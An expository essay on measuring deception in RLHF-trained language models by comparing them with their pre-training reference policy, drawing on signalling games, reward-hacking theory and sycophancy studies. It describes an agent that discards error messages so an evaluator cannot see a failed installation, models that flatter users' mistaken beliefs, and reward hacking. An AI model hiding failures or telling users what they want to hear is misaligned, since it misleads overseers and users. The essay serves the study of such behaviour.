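# The model before RLHF as an honest baseline for measuring deception

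## Preference training, signalling games and why deception needs a comparison

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people rate highly. Developers use it to make an assistant from a program that continues text. People sometimes rate false answers highly, so a model trained on their ratings may come to mislead its users, even though no engineer wanted that.

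To measure such an effect, researchers need a definition of deception that works for a system whose intentions, if it has any, nobody knows how to observe. Biologists had the same problem with fireflies and butterflies, and much AI research has adopted their solution, in which a sender deceives when it misleads a receiver and gains by it, while the receiver often loses. Gains and losses depend on what they are compared with, so a payoff of 8 is a gain if the alternative was 6 but a loss if it was 12. The definition therefore needs a baseline, and one candidate is the same language model before it was trained on human preferences.

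### From predicting text to earning approval

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Developers first train it only to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The result is the base model, which does not behave like an assistant. Lambert (2025) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law and a note about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through RLHF and other later training, treated the prompt as a question, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, and stopped.

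Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the first part of that conversion. Developers collect questions with good answers and continue the same next-token training on them, normally leaving the questions out of the training loss so that the model learns to write answers rather than questions. Lambert puts the early recipes at about 10,000 examples and Tülu 3 at about a million, most of them machine-written. After SFT the model replies in the expected form, but it is still imitating. Training has raised the probability of text that resembles the examples and has included no signal that one answer is better than another.

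That information arrives through a reward model. People look at two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and a second network, typically a copy of the SFT model altered to output a single number, learns to predict their choices. In the standard version, which takes its name from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂, given the prompt x, is

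P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores are predicted to have an even chance of being preferred, while an answer that leads by one point has about a 73 per cent chance. These predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of them, and a reward has no natural zero. If a model earned a reward of 3 for a misleading answer, we can't know whether it gained anything until we compare that with the reward for another answer.

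In the last step the model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts probability towards the answers that scored well. The reward model is only an approximation of what people like, and a strong optimiser will find the places where the approximation fails. Lambert describes runs that ended in repeated text, sudden changes of language, or mathematical reasoning that one could follow to an extremely wrong answer. The usual protection is a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Write π for the model in training and π_ref for the earlier model, the base or SFT model from which preference training starts (the technical literature calls it the reference policy). Training then tries to maximise

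E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets its weight. One can estimate it by sampling answers from π and averaging log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). Suppose the earlier model gave each of two possible answers a probability of 50 per cent, and the trained model now gives the first one 90 per cent. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the earlier model had given the first answer only 1 per cent, the divergence would be about 3.8. The penalty is largest when the trained model favours text that the earlier model gave almost no probability.

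This arrangement is older than chat assistants. In the experiments of *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people chose the best of four candidate texts, a reward model was trained on their choices, and a KL penalty kept the trained model close to the language model it had started from. OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), set the pattern that others copied. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples to produce the SFT model, built the reward model from that, and applied the penalty at every token to limit over-optimisation. They also used the SFT model and GPT-3 as baselines when they judged the quality of the final model, so the method included a before-and-after comparison from early on, for quality if not for honesty. In his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Lambert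 finds some form of the penalty in most RLHF implementations as of 2026, and a statistical survey with the same title still gives the SFT model as the typical π_ref.

The objective also has an exact solution, at least on paper. Lambert derives it:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal preference-trained model is the earlier model with its answers reweighted by reward. Take two answers that were equally likely before training. If one of them scores higher by β, it ends up e times (about 2.7 times) as likely as the other. Real training only approximates this, but the formula makes plain what drives the change and what is missing from it. Truth appears nowhere. A false answer that the reward model scores highly gains probability exactly as a true one would. Nor does the penalty guard honesty as such, since it counts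 changes in the probability of text, and a single "not" can reverse the meaning of an answer at little cost in divergence.

In April 2025, after an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a user told the model they felt like both a "god" and a "prophet", and the model congratulated them on stepping into something very big. Lambert uses the exchange to illustrate sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and notes that preference data can reinforce it when raters value support and confidence over accuracy.

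Anyone who compares a model with an "earlier" version has to specify which version. The choice is obvious in the InstructGPT recipe, which has one SFT model and one round of RLHF. Leading models now go through many rounds of training, including reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and the merging of several specialist models into one. The reference model in a given round may itself be a checkpoint from a previous round of reinforcement learning.

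### Senders, receivers and the loss of intention

The biologists' definition is clearest in a kind of game that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. A sender observes the state of the world, which the receiver does not observe, and transmits a signal. The receiver then chooses an act, and the state and the act together determine each player's payoff. Signals have no meaning in advance. They get their meaning from how often the sender uses them in each state, and the receiver adjusts its probabilities accordingly. In question answering, the state is the true answer, the signal is the text on the screen, and the act is whatever the reader does after reading it. In Lewis's games both players wanted the same thing. Brian Skyrms, in the book *Signals* (2010), took up games in which the players want different things, which makes deception possible.

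Philosophers traditionally held that to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* (2017), Don Fallis and Peter Lewis object that this definition excludes much of the deception in the animal kingdom. A firefly that lures a male of another species by copying the flashes of that species' females has no view about what the male believes. The definition also requires too much of the receiver, who can be deceived without forming a false belief. A large bet in poker may make an opponent fold just by raising a little doubt, even if it doesn't convince them that the bettor holds good cards.

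The old definition used intention to separate deception from honest mistakes and accidents, so a definition without intention needs another way to do this. Most researchers on animal signals use benefit to the sender. If a misleading signal benefits its sender, selection or learning will tend to make it more common, so its recurrence is no accident even though nobody planned it. Fallis and Lewis stress that benefit is part of the definition because it explains why the signal recurs.

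Skyrms counts misinformation as deception when it is "sent systematically and benefits the sender at the expense of the receiver". For him, a signal is misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of any false one. The second condition is too broad, as Fallis and Lewis show with a ball hidden under one of three cups. If you turn over the third cup and find nothing, your probabilities go from one third each to one half, one half and zero. The probability of the other empty cup has risen, even though you have learned something. Fallis and Lewis prefer to call a signal misleading when it leaves the receiver's probabilities, taken as a whole, further from the truth. This has an awkward result for the firefly. When the mimicry first arose, the flash misled males by making a mate seem much more likely than a predator. Once males have adapted to the mixture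 of mates and predators, the same flash only rules out the possibility that neither is nearby and doesn't change their relative probabilities. Fallis and Lewis accept that it no longer misleads, and so no longer deceives. Most readers will find that implausible, but it shows that whether a signal counts as deceptive can depend on when one asks.

The clause about the receiver's expense has less support. Skyrms was undecided about it and thought the choice mattered little. Fallis and Lewis would drop it, partly because white lies are lies, and partly because the receiver's loss doesn't explain why the sender sends the signal. The loss matters to anyone worried about AI systems, whether or not the definition of deception requires it. Like the sender's gain, it is defined by comparison.

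### The definition moves to AI

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind applied the functional definition of deception to language models in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021). They took the definition from William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki's work on animal communication. Deception occurs when a receiver registers something Y from a signaller, the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X, and X is not the case. They changed the definition only to let withholding a signal count. Searcy and Nowicki had excluded silence because animals in a fight or a courtship have no obligation to cooperate, whereas an assistant is supposed to cooperate with its user.

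Kenton and colleagues leave intention out because ascribing intent to existing AI systems is difficult and may remain so. Benefit looks easier to identify, because an AI system, unlike a firefly, has an explicit objective that its designers chose and can measure. They suggest reading benefit as lower loss or higher reward. An untrue statement is then a candidate for deception if it benefits the system, and an error otherwise. They do not require harm to the receiver, because people would want to know about white lies too.

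"Higher reward" needs a baseline, and most of the later literature doesn't specify one. *AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), offers a more formal definition with three conditions. The receiver's action must yield an actual or potential utility gain for the signaller; the action must be a rational response to what the receiver believes; and that belief must be inconsistent with the signaller's own. The definition specifies no baseline for the gain. The third condition is odd in a definition meant to avoid mental states, because it relies on what the signaller believes. Someone applying it to a language model would first have to establish what the model believes.

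The survey is more useful on cases where a model benefits from a falsehood by accident. A model that invents a reference may please a user who never checks it, and so benefit in a thin sense. Chen and colleagues would not call this deception unless the false signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful, recurs reliably in similar contexts, and changes what the receiver believes and does in a way that an intervention could confirm. These are tests for a pattern of benefit, close to what Fallis and Lewis want from sender benefit, and a single transcript could not pass any of them.

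One way to look for such a pattern is to vary the situation while keeping the model fixed. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 language models play simple two-player games. The model chose an action and sent the other player a message about it, and then the other player moved. In some games a false message could win points. In others it could not, because the players' interests coincided, every payoff was zero, or the other player had already moved. Every model misreported its action in at least some conditions, and the models were generally more likely to do so when a false message could win points. The benefit here is points under the instructions in the prompt, not the reward used in training. Because the study compares incentives for the same model, it cannot show whether preference training made the model more or less inclined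 to mislead.

Some researchers think the functional approach claims too much. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a machine that tosses two coins, one to decide whether it will trade on inside information and one to decide whether it will admit doing so. A quarter of the time it trades and conceals the trade. Anyone judging by the output alone would call those runs deceptive, though nothing in the machine selects the concealment for its effect on anybody. The example is a weak objection to the biologists' definition, because the concealment never becomes more frequent as a result of any benefit it brings. The more serious objection is that a false answer can bring a benefit for reasons unrelated to its falsity. A model might favour a falsehood regardless of who is misled by it, and the benefit would then be real but incidental. Shkolnikov would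 look for a model that favours false reports when they protect a gain (denying a trade that took place) but not when they protect nothing (confessing to a trade that did not).

A functional measure can show that training raises approval of a model's answers while leaving readers further from the truth. That effect matters to readers whatever mechanism produces it, but it does not show that the model picks answers because they mislead.

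### One game, two verdicts

The importance of the baseline is easiest to see in a game small enough to work by hand, such as one from Fallis and Lewis. The world is in state S1 or S2 with equal probability, and the receiver chooses among three acts. Each row of the table gives one act's payoffs in the two states.

| Receiver's act | If the state is S1 | If the state is S2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | sender 12, receiver 10 | sender 4, receiver 0 |
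| A2 | sender 0, receiver 0 | sender 0, receiver 10 |
| A3 | sender 12, receiver 6 | sender 12, receiver 6 |

The receiver wants to match its act to the state. A1 is right in S1 and A2 is right in S2, and each gives the receiver 10 when right and 0 when wrong. A3 is the cautious choice and gives it 6 in either state. The sender gets nothing from A2 in either state and its maximum from A3. In S1, A1 gives both players their maximum, but in S2 the receiver's best act, A2, leaves the sender with nothing.

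The sender now mixes its signals. In S1 it sends M1 with probability 3/4 and M3 with probability 1/4. In S2 it sends M1 with probability 3/8, M2 with 3/8 and M3 with 1/4. Fallis and Lewis assume that the receiver makes the best response to this strategy, as it might after long experience with the sender.

M1 is sent twice as often in S1 as in S2, so a receiver who gets it puts the probability of S1 at 2/3. A1 is then worth 6.7 on average against 6 for A3, so the receiver plays A1. M2 is sent only in S2, so the receiver plays A2. M3 is equally common in both states, so the odds stay even. A1 and A2 are then worth 5 each on average, and the receiver plays A3 instead.

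When the sender sends M1 in S2, the receiver's probability for the true state falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Because there are only two states, this leaves the receiver further from the truth however accuracy is measured. The receiver then chooses the wrong action and gets a payoff of 0, while the sender gets 4.

Whether the sender gains from the signal depends on the comparison. Skyrms compares each player's payoff with what that player would have got if the receiver had known the true state for certain. In S2 a fully informed receiver plays A2, which gives the sender 0 and the receiver 10. Compared with that, the sender gains 4 and the receiver loses 10, so the signal counts as deception under Skyrms's definition. If the sender never conveys any information, the receiver plays A3, and in S2 the sender gets 12 and the receiver 6. Compared with that, the sender loses 8 points by misleading the receiver.

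A signal has meaning only within a whole strategy, so it makes sense to average payoffs over the strategy too. With mixed signals, the sender always gets 12 in S1 and averages 3/8 × 4 + 3/8 × 0 + 1/4 × 12 = 4.5 in S2, for an overall average of 8.25. The receiver averages 3/4 × 10 + 1/4 × 6 = 9 in S1 and 3/8 × 0 + 3/8 × 10 + 1/4 × 6 = 5.25 in S2, for an overall average of 7.125. Fallis and Lewis give the sender's averages, rounding 8.25 to 8.3; the receiver's follow from their payoff table.

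| Sender's strategy | Sender's average | Receiver's average |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed signals | 8.25 | 7.125 |
| Full disclosure | 6 | 10 |
| Silence | 12 | 6 |

Compared with full disclosure, the mixed strategy raises the sender's payoff by 2.25 and lowers the receiver's by 2.875, which looks like a clear case of benefiting by harming someone else. Compared with silence, the same strategy, with the same players and signals, lowers the sender's payoff by 3.75 and raises the receiver's by 1.125.

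On average, the receiver does better with this sender than with silence, even though M1 in S2 hurts it under either comparison. The honest signals, M1 in S1 and M2 in S2, each raise the receiver's payoff from 6 to 10. Together they occur three times as often as the misleading signal, M1 in S2, which lowers the payoff from 6 to 0. The sender therefore passes one possible test of a reliable signal mentioned by Kenton and colleagues, that the receiver should do better on average by considering the signal than by ignoring it. A source can be worth listening to overall and still mislead in a particular kind of case, so scoring single answers can give a different result from scoring a whole policy.

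Testing a single signal and testing the whole strategy can also give different results when full disclosure is the baseline for both. In a variant that Fallis and Lewis give in a footnote, the sender sends M1 with probability 4/5 in S1 and 1/2 in S2, and M2 otherwise. By Skyrms's test, the sender still gains by sending M1 in S2, but the whole strategy earns it 5.8, slightly less than the 6 it would have earned by always telling the truth.

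Fallis and Lewis conclude that if benefit belongs in the definition of deception because it explains why a misleading signal persists, it explains M1 in S2 poorly. In the same state, the sender could have used M3, which would have misled nobody and given it a payoff of 12. M1 gives it only 4, which is below its average of 4.5 in that state, so the use of M1 would decline under the standard model of evolving strategies. They argue that the case for calling M1 deception depends on what the sender was doing before. A sender that had been disclosing everything had a reason to change to mixed signals, because its average rose from 6 to 8.25, so M1 in S2 could be an instance of deception. A sender that had been silent went from 12 down to 8.25, so its misleading signal looks like a blunder.

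History matters in that argument because it shows whether the misleading signal arose by benefiting the sender more than the practice it replaced. That earlier practice need not have been honest, or even informative. It may be hard to reconstruct for an animal population, but the developers of a language model trained with RLHF can still put the same questions to π_ref, the earlier model whose probabilities were used to compute the penalty during training. They would have to test whether its answers are closer to full disclosure, to silence or to some muddle of its own.

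## The case for comparing a trained model with its earlier self

### What training changed

A preference-trained model differs from its earlier self only in the preference training, so any systematic difference between their answers to the same prompts is an effect of that training. Comparing the trained model with a human expert or another company's assistant would mix that effect with differences in data, size and design.

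*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) bases its formal account of deception on comparing a model with a reference policy, which it loosely describes as the policy one would have had "in the absence of some intervention". If the intervention is preference training, the reference policy is the earlier model.

Lang and colleagues study an evaluator who sees only part of what a model does. In their main example, an AI agent has to install Nvidia's graphics drivers and then CUDA, a set of programming tools, while the evaluator reads the log. The agent can add a few characters to its command that discard any error messages, so a failed installation leaves no trace. An evaluator who finds nothing about CUDA in the log can't tell whether the agent skipped the step or tried, failed and hid the failure. If the evaluator thinks hiding is unlikely, the agent gets more reward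 by hiding. Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on feedback from such an evaluator, and the agents switched from hiding errors to installing openly at the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

In general terms, let s be the full course of events and G(s) its true worth to the evaluator. The evaluator observes only O(s), gives a probability B(s′ | O(s)) to each course of events s′ that might lie behind it, and rates the work at the average:

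G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′).

A policy π has a true value, J(π) = E[G(s)], and an apparent value, J_obs(π) = E[G_obs(s)], both averaged over everything the policy does. Ordinary RLHF treats the evaluator's choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. Given unlimited comparisons and deterministic observations, it learns G_obs and trains the model to maximise J_obs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) similarly describes classical RLHF as using a wrong model of the evaluator's beliefs in the hope that it will work well anyway.

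The evaluator can err in either direction. The overestimation error E⁺(π) is the average amount by which the evaluator rates the work above its true value, counting zero wherever the rating is fair or too low. The underestimation error E⁻(π) is the same for ratings that are too low. Lang and colleagues then define two faults relative to π_ref:

- *Deceptive inflation*: E⁺(π) > E⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref). The evaluator overrates the model more than before, and the model looks better than before.
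- *Overjustification*: E⁻(π) < E⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref). The evaluator underrates the model less than before, but the work itself has become worse.

Deceptive inflation is close to the biologists' definition of deception. The rise in overestimation corresponds to the misleading signal, and the rise in apparent value corresponds to the sender's benefit. Deceptive inflation doesn't require harm to the receiver, because true value need not fall. Overjustification is a stranger fault, because the evaluator ends up better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting explaining last week's work, which gives the supervisor an accurate picture but leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

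The two faults are connected by a short proof. If the evaluator overrates a piece of work by 3, its overestimation is 3 and its underestimation is 0; if the evaluator underrates it by 3, the figures are 0 and 3. In every case the first figure minus the second equals the apparent worth minus the true worth. Averaging over all the model's work gives

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

Now suppose that training lowers true value and raises apparent value. The left-hand side then grows, so the right-hand side must grow too, which means that E⁺ rose or E⁻ fell. If E⁺ rose, the model shows deceptive inflation, because apparent value also rose. If E⁻ fell, it shows overjustification, because true value also fell. At least one of these faults must be present, whichever policy serves as the reference.

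In a simple case, a model answers questions and a judge accepts or rejects each answer. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. True value is the share of answers that are right, apparent value is the share accepted, and the overestimation error is the share that are wrong but accepted. The table gives invented figures for an earlier model and four possible results of training.

| Per 100 answers | Right | Accepted | Wrong but accepted | Right but rejected |
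|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 50 | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| Less accurate, more persuasive | 46 | 70 | 30 | 6 |
| Less accurate, better at defending right answers | 46 | 66 | 20 | 0 |
| More accurate, more persuasive | 60 | 80 | 25 | 5 |
| More accurate, no more persuasive when wrong | 60 | 70 | 16 | 6 |

The lemma applies to the two models that became less accurate. One shows both deceptive inflation and overjustification. The other shows only overjustification, since the judge accepts no more wrong answers than before, so a fall in accuracy together with a rise in approval is not enough to establish deception. When accuracy and approval both rise, the lemma doesn't apply, and the last two rows show that a fault may or may not appear. The model with 60 right answers and 25 accepted wrong answers still meets the definition of deceptive inflation. It is hard to say whether this should count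 against a model that training has also made more capable and useful.

Lang and colleagues use the policy that maximises true value as their reference, not the earlier model. Their main theorem compares this reference with the policy that maximises apparent value, and concludes that if neither policy maximises both, the apparent-value policy must show at least one of the two faults relative to the reference. Their choice automatically satisfies the lemma's conditions, because no policy can beat the reference on true value or the apparent-value policy on apparent value. With the earlier model as reference, one has to measure whether true value fell. In Lang and colleagues' set-up, the intervention is the evaluator's limited view, so their reference is closer to an ideal correctness-trained model (one trained from the same start but rewarded for true answers) than to the model before training.

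Comparing the trained model with its earlier self measures the total effect of preference training, including changes that any further training would have caused. Attributing a change to the use of approval as the reward also requires a comparison with the correctness-trained model.

Work on reward hacking, where a system scores well on the measured reward and badly on what its designers wanted, is a closer precedent. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) called a proxy reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They found that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this is possible only if one of the two rewards is constant, so hardly any proxy qualifies. Under almost any imperfect reward, then, approval can rise while true value falls, which is the case the lemma starts from.

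Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a less demanding definition of reward hacking, based on the policy from which optimisation starts. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on that base policy's behaviour, and they count it as hacking if a policy optimised for the proxy then earns less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulator, for instance, average speed was a reasonable proxy for short journeys under ordinary human driving. Self-driving cars trained to maximise it blocked the motorway's on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic fast but left the drivers behind them stationary. They call the base policy a "natural baseline" because a designer whose optimised system does worse would have been better off keeping the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same threshold.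 The reasoning also applies to receiver harm wherever a reader could actually have used the earlier model, which is more plausible for an SFT model than for a base model that drifts into unrelated text.

### The senders a reader has learned from

How much an evaluator overrates a model depends on what the evaluator expects of it. Lang and colleagues prove that if evaluators knew a model's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it, apparent value would equal true value on average. They would still misjudge particular pieces of work, but their overestimates and underestimates would cancel. A lasting average gap therefore occurs only if evaluators reason imperfectly or have expectations that fit a different model.

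McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, made the population of senders part of the definition of deception. In that account, as Fallis and Lewis present it, receivers don't know the strategy of any individual sender and respond as they would to an average one. A sender who uses signal M in state S misuses it if two conditions hold:

- P(S | M from this sender) > P(S | M from the population);
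- for some false state S′, P(S′ | M from this sender) < P(S′ | M from the population).

A sender deceives when it misuses a signal in a way that benefits itself. McWhirter's *Deception and Formal Models of Communication* applies this definition to chicks begging for food and to mantis shrimps bluffing.

Confident wrong answers fit the pattern. Suppose that confident answers are right 90 per cent of the time across the population, but only 55 per cent of the time when they come from a certain chatbot. When the chatbot gives a confident answer that is wrong, it misuses confidence, because a reader who expects an average sender would put the chance of error at 10 per cent, while a reader who knows the chatbot would put it at 45 per cent.

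The earlier model might be that population for the people who rate answers during training. If they compare thousands of answers from an SFT model, they may learn how far to trust its confidence. Laidlaw and colleagues make a related point about the reward model. If it learns from ratings of the SFT model's output and generalises well to more of the same, it should track true reward on that output. For raters who had learned this, the average gap between the apparent and true value of the earlier model's answers would be small, and a gap that opened during training would be new.

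Most users learned to interpret writing from people, and a person who gives an exact date or cites a page number has usually looked it up. A base model learns from human writing how often such details appear, but it can produce an exact date whether or not it has the right one. Suppose confident answers are wrong 45 per cent of the time from the chatbot, 40 per cent from the earlier model and 10 per cent from human writers. Using the earlier model as the baseline would hide most of the chatbot's misuse, because the earlier model already departed from the human practice that readers knew.

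Fallis and Lewis raise two objections to McWhirter's definition, and one of them supports using an earlier model as the baseline. If every sender adopts the same misleading strategy, none departs from the population's use, so there is no misuse even though receivers are still misled. Something similar could happen if most of what people read came from chatbots with the same habits. An earlier model's weights don't change, so comparing against it would still reveal the shift. Their other objection is that a sender can misuse a signal without misleading anyone. Suppose the population's use of a signal moves a receiver from even odds over three states to 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, and the first state is the true one. A rogue sender who never uses the signal in the third state has misused it, because the signal from this sender would justify 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Yet the receiver has moved closer to the truth.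 A departure from earlier practice, whether a population's or a model's own, therefore needs a separate test of whether it misled anyone.

### Reinforcement and accident

The earlier model better suits Fallis and Lewis's question about sender benefit, which is whether a misleading signal recurs because of its payoff to the sender. They use the replicator dynamics, the standard model of how strategies evolve. In a given state, a signal becomes more frequent if its payoff is above the sender's current average in that state and less frequent if it is below.

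One of Fallis and Lewis's games shows why current practice can matter more as a baseline than full disclosure. The game has three states, but the sender has only two signals, one for the first state and one for the other two. In the second state, the receiver's cautious response earns the sender 2. If the sender occasionally uses the first state's signal there instead, the receiver takes the wrong action and the sender gets 5. When the sender does this two times in seven, its average in that state is 2.9, and its average over the whole game has risen from 7.3 to 7.6. The misleading signal still earns more than the average in that state, so its use keeps increasing. If the receiver had known the true state, the sender would have earned 10. The misleading signal leaves the sender 5 points short of that, so Skyrms's test finds no deception. Fallis and Lewis count it as deception because the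 sender does better than it did before.

Reinforcement learning also makes answers with above-average rewards more frequent. In the idealised version of RLHF the correspondence is exact. The proof starts from the formula for the ideal preference-trained model, written here for a single prompt:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z,

Rearranging gives log π_ref(y) = log π*(y) − r(y)/β + log Z, and substituting this into the KL term turns the training objective, E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), into

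β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first part doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy.

Now let training pressure grow from nothing by writing t = 1/β and raising t from zero. At t = 0 the policy is the earlier model. Differentiating the formula gives

dπ(y)/dt = π(y) · ( r(y) − average reward under π ),

which is the replicator equation. An answer gains probability at a rate proportional to its lead over the current average, and the earlier model supplies the starting frequencies. In a real model all the answers share one network, so rewarding one can make another more common although it earned nothing itself. Still, a falsehood that became much more frequent under preference training is a far better candidate for deception than one that the earlier model produced just as often.

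### Why the reward cannot fall

The same formula causes the main difficulty for this baseline. The policy π* maximises the reward minus the penalty, and the earlier model is one of the policies it had to beat. The earlier model pays no penalty, because it has not moved away from itself. Therefore

E_π*[r] − β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≥ E_ref[r],

and the gain in average reward is at least β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref), which is never negative. It is zero only if training changed nothing. With two equally likely answers, rewards of 1 and 0, and β set to 1, the average reward goes from 0.50 to 0.73.

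Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result. Let g be any measurable feature of an answer, such as its length or whether it agrees with the user. The change in its average between the earlier model and the ideal trained one is

Cov_ref( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z,

where the covariance is over the earlier model's answers. A feature becomes more common if, among those answers, it tends to go with high reward. When g is the reward itself, the covariance can't be negative, because exp(r/β) rises whenever r does.

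If sender benefit means a rise in training reward over the earlier model, every successful run of preference training produces it, whether the model learned politeness or arithmetic. Lang and colleagues' definition of deceptive inflation has the same problem if J_obs is what training maximises and π_ref is the earlier model. Apparent value is then bound to rise, so only the second of the two conditions, a rise in overestimation, is left to test. The benefit condition was meant to separate deception from honest error, but here it excludes nothing. It did exclude cases in the signalling game where mixed signals earned 8.25 and silence earned 12, because the sender there had not been optimised against its starting point.

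One remedy is to measure benefit with something other than the training reward. Laidlaw and colleagues ran RLHF with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger, more robust one as the true reward. The SFT model scored 16.37 on the larger model. After RLHF, the score fell to 9.16 without a penalty and rose to 16.81 with the best setting of the usual KL penalty. If the larger reward model is a fair stand-in for human approval, training without a penalty raised the proxy reward while lowering the approval it was meant to represent. Since approval from people whose ratings weren't used in training can fall, a rise in it is informative.

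### Measuring the benefit of being wrong

Even a real rise in approval may have nothing to do with a model's falsehoods, because it could come entirely from the model's good answers. The obvious fix is to look at the misleading answers separately. To see how well this works, suppose a prompt has three possible answers and β is 1.

| Answer | Probability before | Reward | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
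| Correct | 50% | 1.0 | 49% |
| Persuasive falsehood | 30% | 1.5 | 48% |
| Clumsy falsehood | 20% | −1.0 | 3% |

Taken one at a time, the falsehoods separate cleanly. Training reinforced the persuasive one and nearly eliminated the clumsy one, so if the trained model still produces the clumsy one now and then, that is a leftover error. An auditor doesn't need the reward model to see this. The formula for π* implies that

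β · log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) = r(y) − β log Z,

so the two models' probabilities reveal whether an answer earned more than the threshold β log Z. That threshold is about 1.02 in the example, between the average reward before training (0.75) and after it (1.19). The correct answer, at 1.0, earned more than the earlier average and still lost a little ground. This is a test that some falsehoods fail, and only a model's own predecessor can supply it. It does not establish that an answer was rewarded for being false, since the persuasive falsehood may owe its extra half point to a clear layout. To find that out, one would have to score the same answer with the error corrected, which means comparing it with a more honest message instead of an earlier model.

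The average reward of the wrong answers to a given prompt also can't fall during training. In the example, it rises from 0.5 to 1.37. Training multiplies the probability of each wrong answer by the same exp(r/β) factor as for any other answer, so the proof that average reward can't fall applies to the wrong answers alone, as it would to any other fixed subset. The average across all prompts could fall only through a shift in which prompts the model gets wrong. Approval of wrong answers is therefore useful evidence when it comes from fresh human judges, as in the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that they accept as correct), but not when it comes from the training reward.

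Training reward can still show whether falsehood gained at the expense of truth. Shapira and colleagues give the change in the share of answers with some bad property as

p(1 − p) · (m_bad − m_good) / Z,

where p is the earlier model's share of bad answers, and m_bad and m_good are the averages of exp(r/β) over its bad and good answers. Nothing fixes the sign. In the example the wrong answers start at 50 per cent, and on average they earn less than the correct one. Light training (β = 2) accordingly reduces them to 48 per cent. At β = 1 they are back up to 51 per cent, and at β = 0.5 they reach 62, because strong optimisation depends on the best-scoring answers and the best-scoring answer is false. Shapira and colleagues warn of this effect, in which a few very highly rewarded bad answers outweigh a lower average.

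They also measured how often real reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake over correcting it. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and produced 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. They then sampled several responses from an instruction-tuned model and kept the one that scored best. As the number of samples grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with users' mistakes more often than the SFT version did. The before-and-after comparison is most useful in cases like this, where it connects a rise in one kind of falsehood to the reward that produced it.

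Shapira and colleagues propose a remedy that uses the earlier model as the standard. They add a penalty for agreement, just large enough that the trained model agrees with users' false beliefs no more often than the earlier model did. They prove that, of all the policies that meet this limit, theirs is the closest to the one ordinary RLHF produces. But if the earlier model went along with 40 per cent of its users' mistakes, the limit allows the corrected model to do the same.

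## The rival comparisons: no message, or the most honest message available

Two other baselines don't use the model before RLHF. The no-message baseline is what the reader would have believed and done without seeing any answer. The most-honest-message baseline is what the reader would have believed and done after seeing the most accurate message the sender could have sent. Both come from the theory of signalling games, and their supporters disagree mainly about whether a sender who knows the truth but withholds it has deceived the reader.

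### Accuracy before and after the signal

Fallis and Lewis's test is whether a signal leaves the receiver's probabilities further from the truth, so applying it requires a measure of inaccuracy. The two common measures are the log score and the Brier score. The log score is −ln p, where p is the probability the receiver gives the true answer. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the receiver's probability for each possible answer and the correct value, which is 1 for the true answer and 0 for the others.

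Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a reader who has skimmed the source gives the true one a probability of 60 per cent. A chatbot argues for the other answer, and the reader drops to 45 per cent. The log penalty rises from 0.51 to 0.80 and the Brier penalty from 0.32 to about 0.61, so the chatbot has misled the reader. With two answers, both penalties always move in the same direction, because each depends only on the probability the reader gives the true answer.

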